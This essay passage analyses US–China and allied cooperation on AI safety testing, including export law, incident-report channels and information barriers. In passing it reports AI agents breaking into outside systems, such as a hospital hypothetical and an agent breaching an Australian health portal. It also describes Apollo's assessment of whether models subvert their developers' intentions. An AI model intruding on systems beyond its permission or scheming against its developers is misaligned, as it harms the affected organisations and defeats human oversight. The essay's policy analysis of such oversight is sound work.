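Infrastructure is riskier because it has many uses. A computing cluster built for safety experiments can also train a more dangerous model. Evaluation can be risky because a good test of a dangerous ability gives developers a target, and methods for eliciting a model's abilities can directly improve the model. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" made it better at many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. But the risk varies a lot within each area. According to the paper, there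 is little harm in sharing general testing software like Inspect, or in working together on tests for biased or false answers.

The ranking covers only risks. The paper doesn't measure benefits, and it says governments shouldn't avoid evaluation and infrastructure just because they are harder. Protocols are safe largely because they contain little new knowledge, which also limits what anyone can learn from them. An official who judged projects by risk alone would approve a shared vocabulary and turn down the tests that might find a dangerous flaw. Verification has a better claim to priority because it can give both sides a reason to believe each other, which they now lack, without making anyone's models more capable.

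Export officials can't restrict most AI safety research, because the regulations exempt work that scientists intend to publish. China has been American researchers' most frequent foreign partner since 2017, although most American papers on AI safety have no foreign co-author. Visas and funding are more likely than export controls to hinder such partnerships. A shared computing cluster would be directly subject to export controls, which are tightening. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that rent out computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

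### When safety help speeds up a rival

RAND's commentary *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (January 2025) is more wary of technical cooperation because many techniques for making AI safer also make it more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, and those people could just as well favour Chinese Communist Party ideology. Tests of a model's hacking ability can also be used to train models to hack. Research into how models work internally has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, which would help Chinese developers who can't buy the best chips.

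Bucknall's four risks cover these examples but not RAND's other argument, which applies even if the safety technique works as intended and leaks nothing. If China's AI became more reliable, China might use it in more places, including weapons, where it would still sometimes fail, just as someone with good seatbelts and brakes may drive faster. American officials withheld permissive action links from Pakistan because they similarly feared that better control over its weapons would encourage Pakistan to keep them at higher readiness.

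Whether the extra use outweighs the extra safety depends partly on how much use grows. If a technique halves a system's chance of failing each time it is used, total failures rise if use more than doubles. If use triples, they rise by half. It also depends on where the failures happen, because one in a missile-warning system could do more harm than a million in customer service.

The argument for withholding a safety technique is strongest when a rival's cautious military is waiting for that technique before deploying its systems. It is much weaker if the rival would deploy them anyway, because withholding the technique then only makes the same deployment more dangerous. Companies in the United States have deployed agents that went on to break into other organisations' systems, so unreliability doesn't always hold deployment back. RAND doesn't estimate how much it holds China back.

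The commentary argues that a lead of even a few months over China in these techniques could matter, especially if progress speeds up. It accepts that there is some truth in the objection that China's researchers will soon discover most of the techniques on their own.

RAND still supports contact with China. It wants American specialists to start meeting their Chinese counterparts now, first on risk management and incident reporting, so that they have the relationships to cooperate later. It also thinks the United States could learn from China, because all three of China's existing AI regulations required some form of incident reporting.

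The two publications largely agree on protocols but differ over verification, which falls into RAND's riskier category because it is technical work. RAND's caution seems right for checks built into chips, since designing those may require detailed knowledge of the hardware. But it's harder to see how a method for confirming the size of a training run would help anyone deploy AI faster.

### Incident reports between governments

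If an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese hospital's network, Washington could send Beijing a short incident report saying which company ran the agent, when the break-in happened and that nobody intended it. This might keep Beijing from treating an accident as an attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would reassure the other in such a case.

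Allies need these reports too. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

The most useful details are often the most sensitive. The receiving government would want to know which software flaw the agent used so that it could protect its other systems, but it could also use the flaw against someone else. Officials in the sending government might classify that detail or argue over it for a week. Because the government itself sends the report, the report could arrive late or incomplete without anyone forbidding it, and even a short delay defeats much of its purpose.

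Washington and Beijing announced a channel for incidents after Trump and Xi met in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The White House referred to "SI incidents", after Trump's preferred term "super intelligence", while the Chinese government referred to AI incidents. The more serious problem was that neither statement defined an incident.

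Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that an AI agent entering websites or other online systems without permission would be a likely trigger for a report between the US and Chinese governments. He said both governments would first have to require their own AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from a Chinese state-media account, goes further and calls for agreement on which events to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if one side fails to report. American officials may resist setting consequences for failing to report, because a binding duty would let Beijing accuse them of hiding something whenever they kept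 details secret.

### The official US–China dialogue

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng chaired the first round of the US-China AI dialogue in September. The governments set the next round for 27 November and prepared it through their trade talks, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese news outlet 聯合新聞網. This arrangement gives the dialogue senior sponsors who already know each other, but it also means that a dispute over tariffs or minerals could delay discussion of AI systems that escape human control.

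On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In Bucknall's terms this is work on protocols, and officials can do it without showing each other a model or a dangerous test. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and, by Bessent's account, agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

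The new chip restrictions came three days before that meeting. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the Treasury and State departments helped draft them, so Bessent's department was tightening controls on Chinese technology while he ran the dialogue. He sees no contradiction, because he thinks the agreement on human control is unrelated to the competition, in which he believes American labs have to keep their lead.

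A joint American and Chinese test of an unreleased model would be much harder to approve than this exchange of practices. The developer would have to agree, export officials would probably object, and members of Congress might ask why Americans were helping a rival, as they did about the laboratory exchange in 1999. Chris McGuire, a former NSC official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the two countries can agree on.

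Unofficial work could go somewhat further. According to the Chinese account, Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, said his state could build trust and a framework for cooperation before the federal government was ready. California can pay for research and host meetings, but it can't issue visas or export licences.

### An American, a Briton and a Chinese citizen at one lab

Suppose an American lab invites three evaluators, one American, one British and one Chinese, to its San Francisco office for the three weeks before a launch. The British and Chinese evaluators have work visas but no green cards.

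The lab first considers giving the evaluators direct access to the model's weights, which would let them retrain the model, remove its safeguards and look inside it for abilities that don't appear in conversation. The American can start immediately, but showing the weights or source code to the British and Chinese evaluators may count as an export to their countries. A Biden administration rule would have controlled the weights of the most capable closed models, but the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Under the ordinary rules, the Briton probably needs no licence, while the answer for the Chinese evaluator depends on the technology and the evaluator's employer. If the lab has received a letter like Lutnick's, both need a licence.

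Because a licence can take 90 days or longer and the evaluation lasts 21 days, the lab's lawyers will probably advise it to leave out the Chinese evaluator, and perhaps the British one, unless it can give those evaluators access that doesn't include the weights.

The lab could instead let all three type prompts at a terminal while an employee watches and the weights stay on the server. The Commerce Department's older opinions suggest that this kind of access isn't an export, but Lutnick's letter covered it anyway.

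The model's answers can be sensitive too. An evaluator who asks for a working attack on a bank's software may get one. The lab could give those tests to the American and British evaluators and ask the Chinese evaluator to check whether the model deceives its users, or whether its safeguards work as well in Chinese as in English. Bucknall and colleagues expect international cooperation to be especially useful for testing models in many languages.

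Supervision takes time, however, which can limit how many tests a team runs. If the model does something dangerous in 5 percent of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent runs is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or 92 percent for 50 runs. If the supervisor has to approve every prompt and the team completes only 10 runs, the chance falls to 40 percent. The team also can't retrain the model, so it may underestimate what someone who stole the weights could get the model to do.

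In a results-only arrangement, the evaluators write 40 tasks, the lab's staff run them, and the team learns that the model completed 23. The team's foreign members never touch the model, so export law restricts very little. But the evaluators have to trust that the lab tested the right version and reported every run. They also have to give the lab their tasks, and the lab could spoil the test by later training on them. A score can also omit the most important finding, since it would still be 23 if the model had completed one task by breaking into a computer it was supposed to leave alone.

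The American could watch the runs and vouch for them. That might satisfy the British government, but the Chinese government would have less reason to take an American's word. Better ways to prove that reported results are accurate, which Bucknall and colleagues call verifiable audits, would help.

The lab could combine the three arrangements. The American would work with the weights, all three participants would send queries on the less sensitive subjects, and everyone would see the agreed results. This would reduce the lab's trouble with export law, but it wouldn't protect the project from an informal request. If the White House asked the lab to share nothing with foreigners until US agencies had finished their own tests, the lab would have to withhold even the score of 23 until then. The combination would at least make the request harder to justify, because officials would have to explain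 why sharing a score was dangerous.

### Design choices

Starting with the least sensitive topics is usually the easiest way to get approval, and it lets people get to know each other before they discuss anything difficult. But it also delays the harder subjects. When topics were split in 1992, plutonium security had to wait while the scientists did physics. An AI project could start with incident definitions and public models but set a date for considering the harder subjects, because without one officials can leave it at the easy stage indefinitely.

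Agreeing the scope in writing beforehand lets a reviewer object before anyone has spent money or shared information. Apollo's work at OpenAI is a good example. Apollo will assess four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests don't bring such behaviour out, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that the company could detect the reasoning behind it. A security official can see from that list that Apollo isn't asking for working cyberattacks. Under the agreement, OpenAI can ask to withhold confidential information from Apollo's reports, but can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. A written scope works less well when a model has an unexpected ability, so an agreement also needs a quick way to add a subject.

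An information barrier would give a foreign institute a yes-or-no answer about a model, much as the nuclear version did for plutonium. The lab and the institute could agree to ask whether a model completes more than half of a set of hacking tasks, run the tasks on a sealed system, and release only the answer. According to Bucknall and colleagues, early demonstrations suggest that such a system can also hide the test questions from the developer.

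But a model's ability is harder to measure than the mass of a piece of plutonium. A clumsy prompt might produce a no where a more skilful tester would have got a yes from the same model. The institute therefore learns more from a yes than from a no. The barrier also hides the transcripts, where a tester might notice something that nobody thought to ask about. The barrier suits a government that wants to know whether a rival's model has crossed a known threshold, but it's a poor way to look for new dangers.

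A standing approval would cover a class of work, such as UK AISI's tests of any new model from a named developer. Officials would have a fixed period, perhaps ten working days, to object to a particular test, and it could proceed if they didn't. Britain's statutory deadlines show that officials can work to a timetable. Security agencies would reasonably worry that officials could miss a dangerous test in a busy week. Letting the agencies extend the period once, if they name the risk, could address this.

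Giving one named official the power to decide would help most where several offices now share it. In 2026 Lutnick, the Office of the National Cyber Director, Bessent and Clayton each held part of that power. A lab with a question about foreign testers could have asked any of the four and received an answer that didn't bind the other three. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, raised the same problem about the incident channel when he asked who would sit at each end. Triolo sensibly suggests dedicated technical staff, but they would also need permission to send a warning at night without calling a meeting of departments. A hostile official could refuse everything, though scientists would still know whom to persuade.

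A standing approval with a deadline would probably help allies most, because the main threat to British testing is delay. Work with China has a greater need for a written scope and information barriers, because the American objection is to what China might learn.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The US government owned the weapons laboratories where Hecker and his colleagues worked, and the Russian state owned their Russian counterparts, but private companies own the leading American AI models. A company can invite foreign testers without asking Washington, which no weapons laboratory could do, and can refuse them for commercial reasons even after Washington has approved. An arrangement with a foreign institute therefore needs the company's consent and, in practice, the government's tolerance. The institute may never learn which it lacked, as UK AISI found when Anthropic released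 Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute a reason.

A model is also much easier to copy than a warhead. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. The owner still has the original after a theft, so an inventory doesn't reveal the loss, and nobody can prove that a thief has deleted every copy. This justifies more caution about access to weights than the nuclear cases suggest. Published safety methods spread just as easily, but since no review can recall them, there is less reason for caution about sharing them.

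Timing also matters more for AI testing than it did for nuclear cooperation. Russian plutonium was still dangerous in 1994, so the work that Washington had held up for two years was still worth doing, and the nuclear laboratories could often resume where they had left off after a slow review. An AI model may have a successor within months, so after a similar wait a tester may be examining a model that its developer has already replaced. The government's argument for delay also concerns a period of months, so a delay long enough to achieve its aim could last until a foreign test was no longer useful.
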